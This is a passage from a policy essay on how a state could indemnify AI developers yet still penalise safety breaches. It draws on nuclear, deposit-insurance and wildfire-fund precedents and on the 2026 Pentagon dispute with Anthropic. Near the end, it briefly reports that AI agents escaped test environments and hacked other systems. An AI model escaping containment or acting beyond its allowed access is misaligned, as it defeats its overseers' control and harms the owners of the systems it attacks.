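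American nuclear law goes further and removes most arguments about fault from victims' claims. Since 1966, the U.S. Code has let the government require insurance policies and indemnity agreements to waive any defence based on the claimant's conduct or the "fault of persons indemnified". The standard forms in the eCFR include these waivers. A plant operator therefore cannot escape a claim by showing that it was careful, though victims must still show that the accident caused their injuries.

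In an AI scheme, victims could then uncover a breach without risking their compensation, and could leave the state to investigate it.

However, the nuclear waivers apply only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Three Mile Island, the most serious accident at an American nuclear power plant, did not count as one, according to *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021). If the threshold is high, victims of a serious accident may still have to argue about fault.

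Trout proposes similar waivers for "Critical AI Occurrences", a broader category that includes events that easily could have caused catastrophic losses as well as events that did. A developer could still argue that the claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it.

### Ending cover for later events

American deposit insurance shows how a government can withdraw its protection gradually. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) normally insures up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank. It can end a bank's insurance for unsafe practices or breaking the law, after giving the bank a chance to correct the problem and holding a hearing.

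Even then, the deposits already in the bank stay insured for between six months and two years, minus any withdrawals. During this period, the bank has to keep paying its insurance premiums and tell its customers that new deposits are uninsured. If a customer has $40,000 in the bank when the insurance ends, adds $10,000 the next week, and the bank fails three months later, the FDIC will protect the $40,000 but not the $10,000.

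An AI scheme could copy this by covering models the developer had already released but not new ones. The cost would be modest. If the chance of a $100 billion disaster is 0.1 per cent a year, as in the earlier examples, six months of continued cover would cost the state $40 million on average. If the breach had doubled that chance, the average cost would be $80 million, and the developer's fees would pay for part of it.

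The period of continued cover gives bank depositors time to move their money, but people whom a model might harm have no similar way to protect themselves, and most do not know that they are at risk. Only the developer and its customers can use the time, by fixing the breach or switching off the model. Nobody can switch off a model whose weights are public, so the state would have to cover harm from existing copies indefinitely or leave some later victims unpaid.

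A developer that is certain to lose its cover may also become careless in the last few months before the cover ends. The state could reduce this danger by keeping inspectors in place and letting the developer regain its cover if it complies.

This approach fully protects people whom the developer has already harmed, even if the developer is insolvent. But it doesn't penalise the developer for that disaster. The only penalty is the loss of future cover, which is a weak threat unless the law forbids the developer to operate without cover.

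### Taking away the developer's own benefits

An indemnity often benefits the company in ways that victims do not share. For example, it may cover the company's legal costs. According to *Price-Anderson Act Reauthorization* (Guttman, 2002), the US government generally pays both the legal costs and the damages of its Energy Department nuclear contractors, however badly they behaved. A state could keep paying the damages but refuse to pay the legal costs.

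If defending against claims from a $100 billion disaster cost $500 million, this penalty would take 10 per cent of the smaller developer's assets but only 0.25 per cent of the larger one's. The developer might also stop contesting inflated claims, which would leave the state with more damages to pay. The state would do better to defend against the victims' claims itself and make the developer pay for any legal dispute over the breach.

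A cap on what the developer must pay is usually worth far more to it than its legal costs. California has built a large compensation scheme around the threat of losing such a cap.

### California's wildfire fund

In California, an electric utility is generally liable for property damage from any fire its equipment starts, even if it was not careless. The state created a wildfire fund in 2019 to stop such claims from bankrupting its three big private utilities, after fires that included the 2018 Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise. Legal Planet's *California wonders if it is doing wildfire risk all wrong* (2025) reports that the fund was originally due to raise $21 billion, half from the utilities and half from their customers.

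A claim goes through five steps:

1. The utility settles with a victim or loses in court.
2. Once its losses exceed its required insurance, the utility asks the fund for the money.
3. The fund's administrator checks that any settlement was a reasonable business decision, then pays the utility, which pays the victim.
4. The California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator, later decides whether the utility acted prudently.
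5. The utility repays the fund for the share of the costs that the regulator attributes to its imprudence, up to a cap.

The victim's payment therefore comes before the decision about the utility's conduct and does not depend on it.

A utility also has strong reasons to hold a safety certificate from the state safety office. Under the California Legislature's *AB 1054* (2019), a utility with a certificate is presumed to have acted reasonably unless somebody raises serious doubt about its conduct, whereas a utility without one has to prove that it acted reasonably.

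The California Legislature's *§ 3292* caps a utility's repayments at 20 per cent of its shareholders' investment in its transmission and distribution network, less other repayments the utility has made or owes over a three-year period. The utility loses the cap if it had no valid certificate on the day the fire started, or if the administrator finds that it caused the fire through "conscious or willful disregard of the rights and safety of others".

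The certificate rule is so strict that a utility would lose its cap if its certificate expired the day before a fire, even if the lapse had nothing to do with the fire. This would be a bad rule for an indemnity, but fire victims lose nothing by it. The rule is also easy to enforce, like the deadlines for adopting flood maps, whereas a utility would probably contest the administrator's finding that it had consciously disregarded safety.

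The certificate is weak because it does not distinguish between utilities. CPUC's *SB 254 Study Information and Recommendations* (2026) notes that every large private utility now has one. The threat of losing the cap may have encouraged utilities to get certified, but once they are, the rule does not penalise them for neglecting a dangerous power line.

### The Eaton fire

The fund's biggest test so far is the Eaton fire of January 2025, which killed 19 people near Los Angeles and destroyed or damaged more than 9,000 homes and businesses. In August 2026, fire officials found that Southern California Edison's equipment had caused the fire, according to ABC News' *Southern California Edison equipment blamed for 2025 Eaton Fire in Los Angeles* (2026). They traced it to electrical arcing on a transmission tower that had been out of service since 1971.

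According to the *Quarterly Report 10-Q* (2026), filed in July by the utility's parent company, Edison International, customers fund the first $1 billion of cover, with shareholders contributing at most $12.5 million. The wildfire fund has about $21 billion available for claims above that. If the regulator finds that Edison was imprudent, the utility will have to repay up to a cap of about $4.3 billion. Because Edison has held a certificate since July 2019, it can now lose that cap only if the administrator finds conscious or wilful disregard.

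Edison says it cannot yet estimate its total losses, but suppose they reach $15 billion and the fund pays $14 billion. If the regulator attributes a fifth of the fund's costs to imprudence, Edison repays $2.8 billion, which is below the cap. If it attributes all of them, Edison repays $4.3 billion with the cap or $14 billion without it. Losing the cap would then cost the company $9.7 billion, and the victims would receive $15 billion either way.

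Nobody knows yet whether California will impose such a penalty. The regulator normally reviews a utility's conduct only after the utility has settled all or nearly all claims, and no utility has received a final decision under the 2019 rules. The fund has paid out very little. By April 2025, it had reimbursed PG&E about $349 million for the 2021 Dixie fire, according to the California Wildfire Fund's *CWF Media Explainer Terms and Questions* (2025).

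Victims of the Eaton fire are also still waiting for compensation. By the end of June 2026, almost 18 months after the fire, Edison had recorded $1.6 billion of losses from settlements but paid only $517 million, and it had not drawn any money from the fund. About 32,000 people were suing it. Edison also runs a programme that pays people directly if they give up their right to sue, but only a fraction of survivors had used it by October (Dixon, 2026, *Why quick compensation hasn't replaced Eaton fire lawsuits*).

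Part of the delay comes from a dispute over whether Edison is liable without proof of carelessness. Edison argues that a power line idle for more than 50 years is no longer the kind of public infrastructure that California's strict liability rule covers. The judge refused to rule for either side on the question, and a trial is due in late January 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire* (2026).

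An AI indemnity could have the same problem. A state can promise to pay victims despite the developer's breach, but victims may still wait years for the courts to decide whether the developer owes them anything. Clear liability rules would probably help victims as much as the promise would.

The payer also needs some control over settlements, because a company spending the fund's money has less reason to bargain hard. California's administrator normally approves settlements with insurers at up to 40 per cent of the claimed amount and must find a specific justification for approving more. Bloomberg Law's *Southern California Edison Enters Eaton Fire Settlement Pact* (2025) reported that Edison agreed in September 2025 to pay one insurer 52 per cent of its claims. The insurer had paid its customers about $500 million, so Edison would owe it about $260 million.

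California protected victims less well when a utility was already insolvent and least able to pay them itself. PG&E was in bankruptcy when the 2019 law passed. For fires between then and its exit from bankruptcy, the fund would pay no more than 40 per cent of each claim, and victims had to seek the rest in the bankruptcy proceedings.

The fund also pays the utility rather than the victims. If a utility collapsed before passing it on, its other creditors might try to claim the money. An AI backstop could avoid this by paying victims directly.

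Finally, the cap lasts only as long as the fund does. If the administrator closes the fund because it has run out of money, every utility loses the cap, including those that followed the rules. A company has less reason to follow the rules if it may lose the benefit anyway. The California Legislature has created a successor account that keeps a cap with the same two exceptions (*Public Utilities Code section 3299.10*). But lawmakers failed to agree on a broader plan in August 2026, and shares in California's utilities fell sharply because investors feared unlimited liability, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Pushing for Wildfire Liability Deal Before Lawmakers Depart* (2026).

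### Fining the company and keeping the indemnity

Price-Anderson also covers private contractors that run nuclear sites for the US Department of Energy. In the 1980s, Congress considered whether these companies should bear the cost of accidents caused by their gross negligence. Brown, a lawyer who wrote the legislative history for a group of the contractors, agrees with them but records both sides of the argument in detail.

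Keiki Kehoe, who testified for several environmental groups in 1985, proposed that the department compensate the public in full and then be required to sue any contractor whose negligence had caused the accident. Morris Udall, who chaired the House Interior Committee, did not want the government to bear the entire cost of an accident that was "the fault of a reckless contractor". He drafted a bill that would have let the government recover its money after wilful or wanton conduct by a contractor's directors or executives.

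The Energy Department first said it would not object to recovering money after gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Four months later, it argued that these terms were too imprecise and that the uncertainty might drive contractors away. The contractors said courts could not reliably tell one degree of negligence from another, so there would be more lawsuits. They also warned that recovery would undermine one of the indemnity's main advantages, its coverage of anyone liable for an accident, including subcontractors. Nuclear insurers told Congress that a private market for this risk was very unlikely to develop.

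The contractors' threat to leave was fairly plausible. Many of them ran government facilities for little profit, and the department feared being left with less competent companies that had few assets to lose. This argument is weaker for AI developers, which build their models for their own profit. The complaint about vague terms is more persuasive if a breach would deprive victims of compensation. Under Kehoe's proposal, victims would already have their money, so the uncertainty would affect only the company and the government.

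Congress repeatedly rejected the right of recovery and turned to fines. In April 1987, a Senate committee voted 15 to 2 for penalties that included fines of up to $10 million after a nuclear incident. Contractors wrote to object, and the energy secretary said he would recommend a presidential veto if the penalties were too severe. The next month, the committee adopted a milder version by 12 to 7, exempted certain contractors at nine named facilities and refused to restore the $10 million fine.

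The final U.S. law, the *Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988*, let contractors keep their indemnity even for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. But the Department of Energy could fine them for breaking nuclear safety rules, and individuals could face criminal penalties for deliberate violations. Congress rejected another attempt to make contractors repay the government before it renewed the scheme in 2005.

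The government has paid only two substantial settlements in more than sixty years, mostly because there has been no major accident. Brown considers the system a success because of this record, but it is weak evidence that the fines made contractors more careful.

The fines were small for the risks involved. The 1988 limit was $100,000 a day for each violation, so a violation that lasted 30 days could cost a contractor $3 million. The developer in the earlier example gained $35 million by skipping a safety test. It would still profit after paying a $3 million fine, even if the government discovered every breach.

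A surcharge could be much larger and still be affordable. Suppose the state added $100 million to a developer's annual fee whenever it proved a breach. With a 50 per cent chance of proof, the expected surcharge would be $50 million, enough to deter the developer from skipping the test. Even the developer with $5 billion could pay the surcharge, and the state could impose it without waiting for a disaster.

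A surcharge that falls due only after a disaster is less reliable. Guttman raised this doubt about the nuclear industry's shared layer, which required owners to contribute about $84 million per reactor after a severe accident. Studies had found that utilities could not afford payments of more than $32 million. The owner of the largest American fleet at the time, which had sixteen reactors, would have owed about $1.3 billion, possibly while regulators were shutting its other plants for safety reasons.

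A penalty can also fall on the people who run the company. After the Eaton fire, Edison's parent company cut its top executives' bonuses by 40 per cent, as Bloomberg Law's *Edison Slashing Top Executive Bonuses After Deadly LA Fire* (2026) reported. The company chose this penalty itself, but a state could make similar cuts a condition of its indemnity. A pay cut could worry executives even when bankruptcy limits what the company can lose, and it would not reduce the money available to victims.

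### A solvent and an insolvent developer

The table shows each design applied to the same $100 billion disaster, assuming that the state proves a breach and enforces the penalty. The cap uses California's 20 per cent figure but applies it to all the developer's assets.

| Design | Victims receive | Developer with $200 billion loses | Developer with $5 billion loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forfeiture | $100 billion from the richer developer's disaster, $25 billion from the poorer one's | $80 billion | $5 billion |
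| State pays, then uses recourse | $100 billion | $80 billion | $5 billion |
| Cover ends for later events only | $100 billion | Future cover, and perhaps its business | Future cover, and perhaps its business |
| Loss of a cap on repayments | $100 billion | $80 billion instead of $40 billion | $5 billion instead of $1 billion |
| $100 million surcharge before a disaster | $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million |

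Recourse and losing a repayment cap are both strong penalties for the richer developer. But with a cap, a careless developer that keeps its certificate may repay only $40 billion of the $80 billion the state paid out.

The surcharge is probably the best deterrent for the poorer developer, although it looks like the smallest penalty in the table. With a 0.1 per cent annual chance of disaster and a 50 per cent chance of proof, the threat of losing $5 billion costs the developer only $2.5 million a year in expectation, even if enforcement is certain. The expected surcharge at the same chance of proof is $50 million. Breaches may be harder to find before a disaster prompts an investigation, but even at a 10 per cent chance of proof, the expected surcharge would be $10 million.

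None of the designs can make the poorer developer pay for the disaster. The state has to find $75 billion that it cannot recover.

### Whether paying victims removes the penalty

The state can pay victims whatever the developer has done and still penalise the developer, provided it then recovers what it can from the developer. Suppose a developer with $60 billion causes $80 billion of harm. It loses the full $60 billion whether the money goes to the victims under ordinary forfeiture or to the state through recourse. With recourse, the state bears the remaining $20 billion instead of the victims.

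Paying victims could strengthen the threat, because the state could no longer justify waiving the penalty on the grounds that victims would go unpaid. If protecting victims raised the chance of enforcement from 20 to 50 per cent, the expected penalty in the earlier example would rise from $6 million to $15 million a year. Nobody has measured this effect, and the state might still want to spare the developer for other reasons.

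The objection is more convincing when the victims are also the developer's customers. A hospital that expects the state to cover its losses may choose a cheap model from a developer with a poor safety record. Trout argues that market pressure adds to the effect of liability when a product harms its buyers, but this pressure is much weaker when the product harms outsiders. A backstop could therefore pay bystanders in full but leave business customers to bear part of their losses, as a deductible does.

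Once a guarantee has paid the victims, they may lose interest in pursuing the developer, and officials may prefer a quiet settlement to years of litigation against a struggling company. Kehoe's 1985 proposal guarded against this by requiring the Energy Department to sue negligent contractors instead of leaving the decision to its officials.

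## Whether a state would withdraw cover from a firm it depends on

A state whose own departments rely on a developer's models has a reason to keep that developer in business, even if it has no wish to be charitable. A developer in breach might therefore expect a waiver. The argument has four steps:

1. The state needs the developer's services.
2. No rival could replace them quickly.
3. Losing cover would interrupt them.
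4. Officials would therefore waive the penalty.

The United States unintentionally tested this argument in 2026 when it tried to cut off Anthropic, a leading developer whose models the US military was using.

### Whether the state needs one particular developer

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government. These details come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

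The order describes a meeting in February 2026 at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". Hegseth warned that the department might use the Defense Production Act to designate Anthropic as essential to national security and compel it to supply its models without restrictions. A government would probably not make this threat if it could easily do without the models. But Hegseth also told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors.

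Some agencies stopped using Claude much faster than others. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, blocked access on the day President Trump told agencies to stop using it, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within about a week. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months. Trade associations told the court that their members might have to re-engineer products to keep their military contracts.

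This delay largely determines whether the state should waive a forfeiture. In an earlier example, enforcing a forfeiture saved the state $25 billion. If losing the developer's services cost the country $1 billion a day and customers could switch within 10 days, the interruption would cost at most $10 billion, so enforcement would still be better. If they needed 60 days, it would cost $60 billion and a waiver would be better.

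Switching developers could be harder after a disaster than it was in 2026. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic gave officials no reason to doubt other companies' models. If a model had just helped someone attack a power grid, officials would want to know whether rival models had the same weakness before moving military systems to them. The rival companies would also need enough computing capacity to serve the extra customers.

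Competition with China might make the US government more protective of the AI industry, which Trout notes that administrations of both parties increasingly regard as critical. Gregory Allen's paper for CSIS describes how China uses state insurance policy to speed up its adoption of AI, and argues that the United States is accidentally slowing its own adoption.

But this is a reason to protect the American industry as a whole, not each company in it. If several American developers are roughly level, one can fail without giving China the lead, especially if its engineers and computing capacity go to the others. The argument for a waiver is much stronger if one developer is far ahead.

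### Whether losing cover would interrupt the service

Losing an indemnity costs a developer money, but it doesn't switch off the developer's models. Retrospective forfeiture could bankrupt the company, yet bankrupt companies often keep operating while a court reorganises their debts. PG&E, the Californian utility, supplied electricity throughout its bankruptcy.

An AI developer would probably survive bankruptcy less well than a utility. Its best staff could leave for a rival within weeks, and it might need new investment to pay for computing. Customers who use a model through the developer's own service would lose access if that service closed.

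The government's position is somewhat safer. According to the California order, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model after supplying it for the Pentagon's systems. If the company collapsed, the copy already in use would keep working, as long as the Pentagon still had the right to use it and somebody maintained the computers.

The copy would slowly become outdated, however. In a related case, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) said that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The court was explaining why the department had to worry about future versions of Claude, but the same point applies if a supplier goes bankrupt. The government would have some months to find a replacement, but not several years.

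Prospective forfeiture would interrupt a developer's service only if the law or the developer's customers required the developer to have cover. Even then, the state could protect its own supply. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets defence agencies indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks. Under a law like that, the Pentagon could cover a developer's military work even if the developer lost its cover for everything else.

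So the claim that forfeiture would interrupt essential services is the weakest part of the argument, and a plan for keeping the models running during a bankruptcy would weaken it further. Officials may still believe the claim in the first days after a disaster, when they have little time to check it and the developer has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

### How officials have treated suppliers they needed

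#### Pfizer

In September 2009 the drug company Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion to settle criminal and civil cases over its marketing. It had promoted the painkiller Bextra and other drugs for uses that regulators had not approved. Federal law generally excludes companies convicted of serious health-care fraud from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans. Excluding Pfizer could have ruined the company and left patients in these programmes without coverage for its medicines.

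Prosecutors instead accepted a guilty plea from a subsidiary, Pharmacia & Upjohn Company Inc., which was excluded in Pfizer's place. CNN's *Feds found Pfizer too big to nail* (2010) reported that the subsidiary was a shell company that had never sold a drug. Pfizer paid a large sum but lost almost nothing from the exclusion.

Pfizer is the strongest example for the dependence argument. Many of its medicines had patents, so no rival could legally make them, and doctors could not always switch a patient to something else. An AI developer rarely has that kind of monopoly. But it could use a subsidiary as Pfizer did, by releasing its riskiest models through one with few assets. The indemnity's conditions and penalties would therefore have to apply to the parent company.

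#### Boeing

In July 2003 the US Air Force suspended three Boeing units from new federal contracts. It had found that Boeing held thousands of pages of Lockheed Martin's documents while the two companies were competing to launch military satellites. The Air Force also moved seven launches, worth about $1 billion, from Boeing to Lockheed.

The suspension lasted until March 2005, but the Air Force granted waivers so that it could still buy some launches from Boeing. It could punish Boeing because Lockheed was available. But it also wanted to keep two companies able to launch its satellites in case one company's rocket failed, which was a reason not to exclude Boeing for good.

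The market for frontier AI is more like this than like the market for patented drugs. A government with three or four capable suppliers could suspend one for a year, but would not want to lose that supplier permanently and have less choice.

#### BP

BP was one of the US military's main fuel suppliers when the Environmental Protection Agency suspended it from new federal contracts in November 2012. The agency cited a "lack of business integrity" in BP's conduct over the Deepwater Horizon disaster. BP also could not obtain new drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico. It sued, and the British government supported it in court. The suspension lasted until March 2014, when BP accepted five years of ethics and safety monitoring.

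BP's importance to the military did not protect it, which counts against the argument. But other companies could supply fuel, and BP kept its existing contracts. The agency also waited more than two and a half years after the explosion to act, by which time BP had agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter and other crimes. An official deciding whether to enforce a forfeiture might have to act much sooner and with less evidence.

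In all three cases, officials imposed some penalty while protecting the supplies they needed. That makes a complete waiver for an AI developer less likely than the dependence argument implies. A government would more likely exempt military work, postpone the decision, or accept a smaller payment. The threat of a penalty would still have some deterrent effect, but a developer that expected this treatment would take the stated penalty much less seriously.

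### Too big to debar

Debarment is a formal ban on receiving government contracts. In *FCPA Sanctions: Too Big to Debar?* (2011), the legal scholars Drury Stevenson and Nicholas Wagoner argued that debarring companies that break the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials, would deter bribery better than fining them. They added that the government hardly ever debarred the large contractors it relied on. For example, Siemens paid American authorities $800 million in 2008 over a worldwide bribery scheme, but the Pentagon's supply agency still judged it fit to receive contracts.

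Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, replied in *A House of Cards Falls* (2012) that under federal rules, agencies should exclude contractors to protect the government, not to punish them. A company that has dismissed the people responsible and improved its controls may be safe to buy from again, so officials can be right not to debar it, even if it is small. On this view, the lack of debarments does not prove that officials were afraid to act.

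Tillipman's reply is persuasive about debarment but much less so about retrospective forfeiture. Forfeiture is meant to make a developer pay for a past breach, which later reforms do not undo. A developer that concealed a dangerous test result could replace its entire board after the disaster and still owe the money. If officials then waived the forfeiture because the company had reformed, other developers would learn that they could hide test results and reform later.

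The case for leniency is stronger for prospective forfeiture. A developer that has fixed the problem should be able to get its cover back, as Boeing and BP regained access to contracts.

### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

Anthropic's terms banned the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons that kill without human control. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not caught up with AI surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree.

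When Anthropic refused, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, from 2010 and 2018, that let the department exclude suppliers that might compromise its systems.

#### The cost to the company

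Anthropic told the California court that the full measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

Much of this loss was projected. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked the presidential order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law. The administration then took steps to let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

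The designation under the 2018 law remained in place. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against military needs during a war (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in early June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

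#### Two courts and two laws

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. The Pentagon had suggested that the company might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and its remaining objection was that officials did not trust the company. The government planned to appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*).

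On 25 September, however, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. It read the law as covering anybody who might manipulate a product to stop it from working, whatever their motive. The decision lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and bar its use in defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

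On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

#### What the dispute implies about dependence

The government was willing to harm a developer whose models it used, even during a war. This is strong evidence that a state's dependence on a firm does not guarantee the firm protection.

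Officials still behaved as if they needed the company. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during that time. The day after the formal designation, the senior Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with cybersecurity uses. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Mythos around the same time.

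Judge Lin saw this behaviour as a sign that officials did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur. It also resembles the Boeing case, in which the government punished a supplier but kept buying what it needed.

Dependence may even have made the government harsher. The more the military relied on Claude, the more officials objected to a private company limiting its use. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argued that a company cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Some safety breaches could provoke a similar reaction. If a developer hid a security flaw in a model that the Pentagon was using, the Pentagon's reliance on the model would be a good reason to act quickly.

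### Other government actions in 2026

Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, came closer to making a threat over safety in October. After Anthropic disclosed a breach, the task force told developers to report incidents immediately and repair any harm. It said late notification and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated", as Eastland reported, but did not specify a penalty. Its softer approach in November may have been a sensible way to get more information, but it did little to make the October warning more credible.

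The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be expensive and could force it to change how it designs its models.

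Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher, so a company with $50 billion of turnover could be fined up to $1.5 billion. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers these tests.

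| Action | Stated reason | Cost so far | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and White House measures against Anthropic | The company's refusal to allow all lawful uses, and a loss of trust | Some lost government business, with billions of dollars at risk | One designation struck down, the other upheld, with a rehearing request outstanding in mid-November |
| AI task force warning | Late disclosure and poor handling of incidents | None announced | Softer recommendations followed in November |
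| Federal Trade Commission investigation | Possible breaches of consumer protection law | Legal and management costs | No penalty announced |
| European Commission plans | AI agents that escaped from tests and hacked other systems | No fine | Formal investigations expected |

The Trump administration also used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Allen mentions this only in passing and doesn't say why the controls were imposed, what they cost Anthropic or how long they lasted. Governments normally use export controls because of what foreign actors could do with a technology, and a developer can face them without having broken any rule. The controls are therefore weak evidence that a government would enforce a safety condition.

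### Punishing a developer for the wrong thing

In the most severe of these actions, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to remove restrictions that the company considered necessary for safety. That action did not involve a breach of safety rules. The actions over safety incidents have so far led to subpoenas, warnings and plans, but no known penalty.

The contrast is not entirely fair, because careful investigations take time and American developers have had few binding federal safety rules to break. The Federal Trade Commission may yet impose heavy penalties. Even so, the two kinds of decision are different. Officials acted within hours of their deadline against a company they felt had defied them, but they might not act as quickly against a cooperative company that had skipped a safety test.

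If a developer thinks that angering officials is the main way to lose government support, it will put its effort into staying on good terms with them. It may agree to risky military uses of its models, or avoid criticising government policy, and then expect a waiver if auditors discover a breach.

On a more optimistic interpretation, developers may now take the threat of forfeiture more seriously. Before 2026, a developer might have assumed that no American government would dare to damage a leading AI company, but it can no longer be sure of that. The effect would be stronger if officials had acted over a safety breach.

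### Forfeiture as a political weapon

Officials could threaten to withdraw billions of dollars of cover to make a developer meet demands unrelated to safety, such as accepting a contract term, changing how a chatbot discusses politics, or ending a public campaign. The threat alone might be enough, because a developer that could not buy equivalent insurance elsewhere, or could not legally operate without cover, would have a strong reason to give in.

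Judge Karen Henderson similarly warned in her D.C. Circuit dissent that, under the majority's reading of the 2018 law, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat too. Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, and that every contractor whose views the government disliked was now at risk, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

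#### How the wording affects the risk

The two supply-chain laws show how much room for misuse a definition can leave. The 2010 law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. Judge Lin held that Anthropic did not fit this description. The 2018 law refers to "any person" and includes the word "manipulate", which the D.C. Circuit majority read as covering a supplier with good intentions. The appeals court said it did not dispute Judge Lin's conclusions about the narrower law.

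An indemnity that ended if a developer "endangered national security" would give officials similar freedom. They could withdraw it from a company that concealed a dangerous capability, but also from one that refused to help with surveillance. A fixed deadline for an audit report would be harder to abuse as well as easier to enforce.

Suppose a developer's safety framework forbids anyone from using its models to control weapons without human approval, and following the framework is a condition of its cover. If the Pentagon then demanded that use, the developer would have to break its framework or defy the government. A statute could prevent this by barring the government from withdrawing cover because a developer kept to its published safety limits. The government could still buy from someone else.

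#### What the courts can do

Courts offer some protection against a forfeiture imposed for political reasons. Judge Lin asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, and then whether the government would have acted the same way without them. The evidence was unusually good because Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company on social media before the Pentagon completed its formal assessment. More discreet officials would leave less evidence. Even with this record, the D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic over the contract term, not its views on regulation.

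The courts also disagreed about procedure. Judge Lin held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the penalty. The D.C. Circuit accepted a chance to respond afterward, because it thought the department needed to act quickly and Anthropic's later response had not changed the decision. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

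If a developer needs cover to operate, it matters a great deal whether the hearing comes before or after the state withdraws that cover. Almost seven months passed between the Pentagon's formal designation and the appeals court's decision. A developer that made $5 million a day and had to close for that long would lose about $1 billion, even if it eventually won. Holding the hearing first would prevent this in ordinary cases. If a model were already causing harm, the state could suspend cover first and hold the hearing within days.

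#### The effect on deterrence

Political misuse would weaken deterrence much as indiscriminate public anger does, by narrowing the gap in expected losses between developers that comply and those that breach. In the earlier example, where enforcement was certain and the chance of proof was 50 per cent, the developer worth $60 billion faced an expected loss of $30 million a year if it breached and none if it complied.

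Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that, after a disaster, officials would find a political excuse to withdraw cover from a developer that would otherwise have kept it. The chance of losing cover rises from 50 to 60 per cent for a developer in breach, and from zero to 20 per cent for one that complies. Their expected losses are $36 million and $12 million a year, so complying is worth $24 million instead of $30 million. If following its safety framework irritated officials enough to raise the compliant developer's chance of losing cover to 40 per cent, complying would be worth only $12 million.

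Officials could also abuse waivers by excusing a developer that had supported the president or agreed to a favourable contract. Courts are much less likely to correct this than an unfair withdrawal of cover. A developer that loses its cover unfairly will sue, as Anthropic did, but a favoured developer that keeps its cover will not complain, and neither will victims who have received their money. Rival developers might object, but American courts would usually require them to show that the waiver had harmed them directly.

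## Proving a breach without discouraging disclosure

Before officials can enforce or waive a forfeiture, somebody has to prove that the developer broke a condition. How hard this is depends largely on how the condition is worded. Most of the evidence is in the developer's own records, and a developer that expects a severe penalty has a good reason not to disclose them.

### What the state would have to prove

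A missed filing is the easiest breach to prove, because the state only has to show that a report was due on a certain date and did not arrive.

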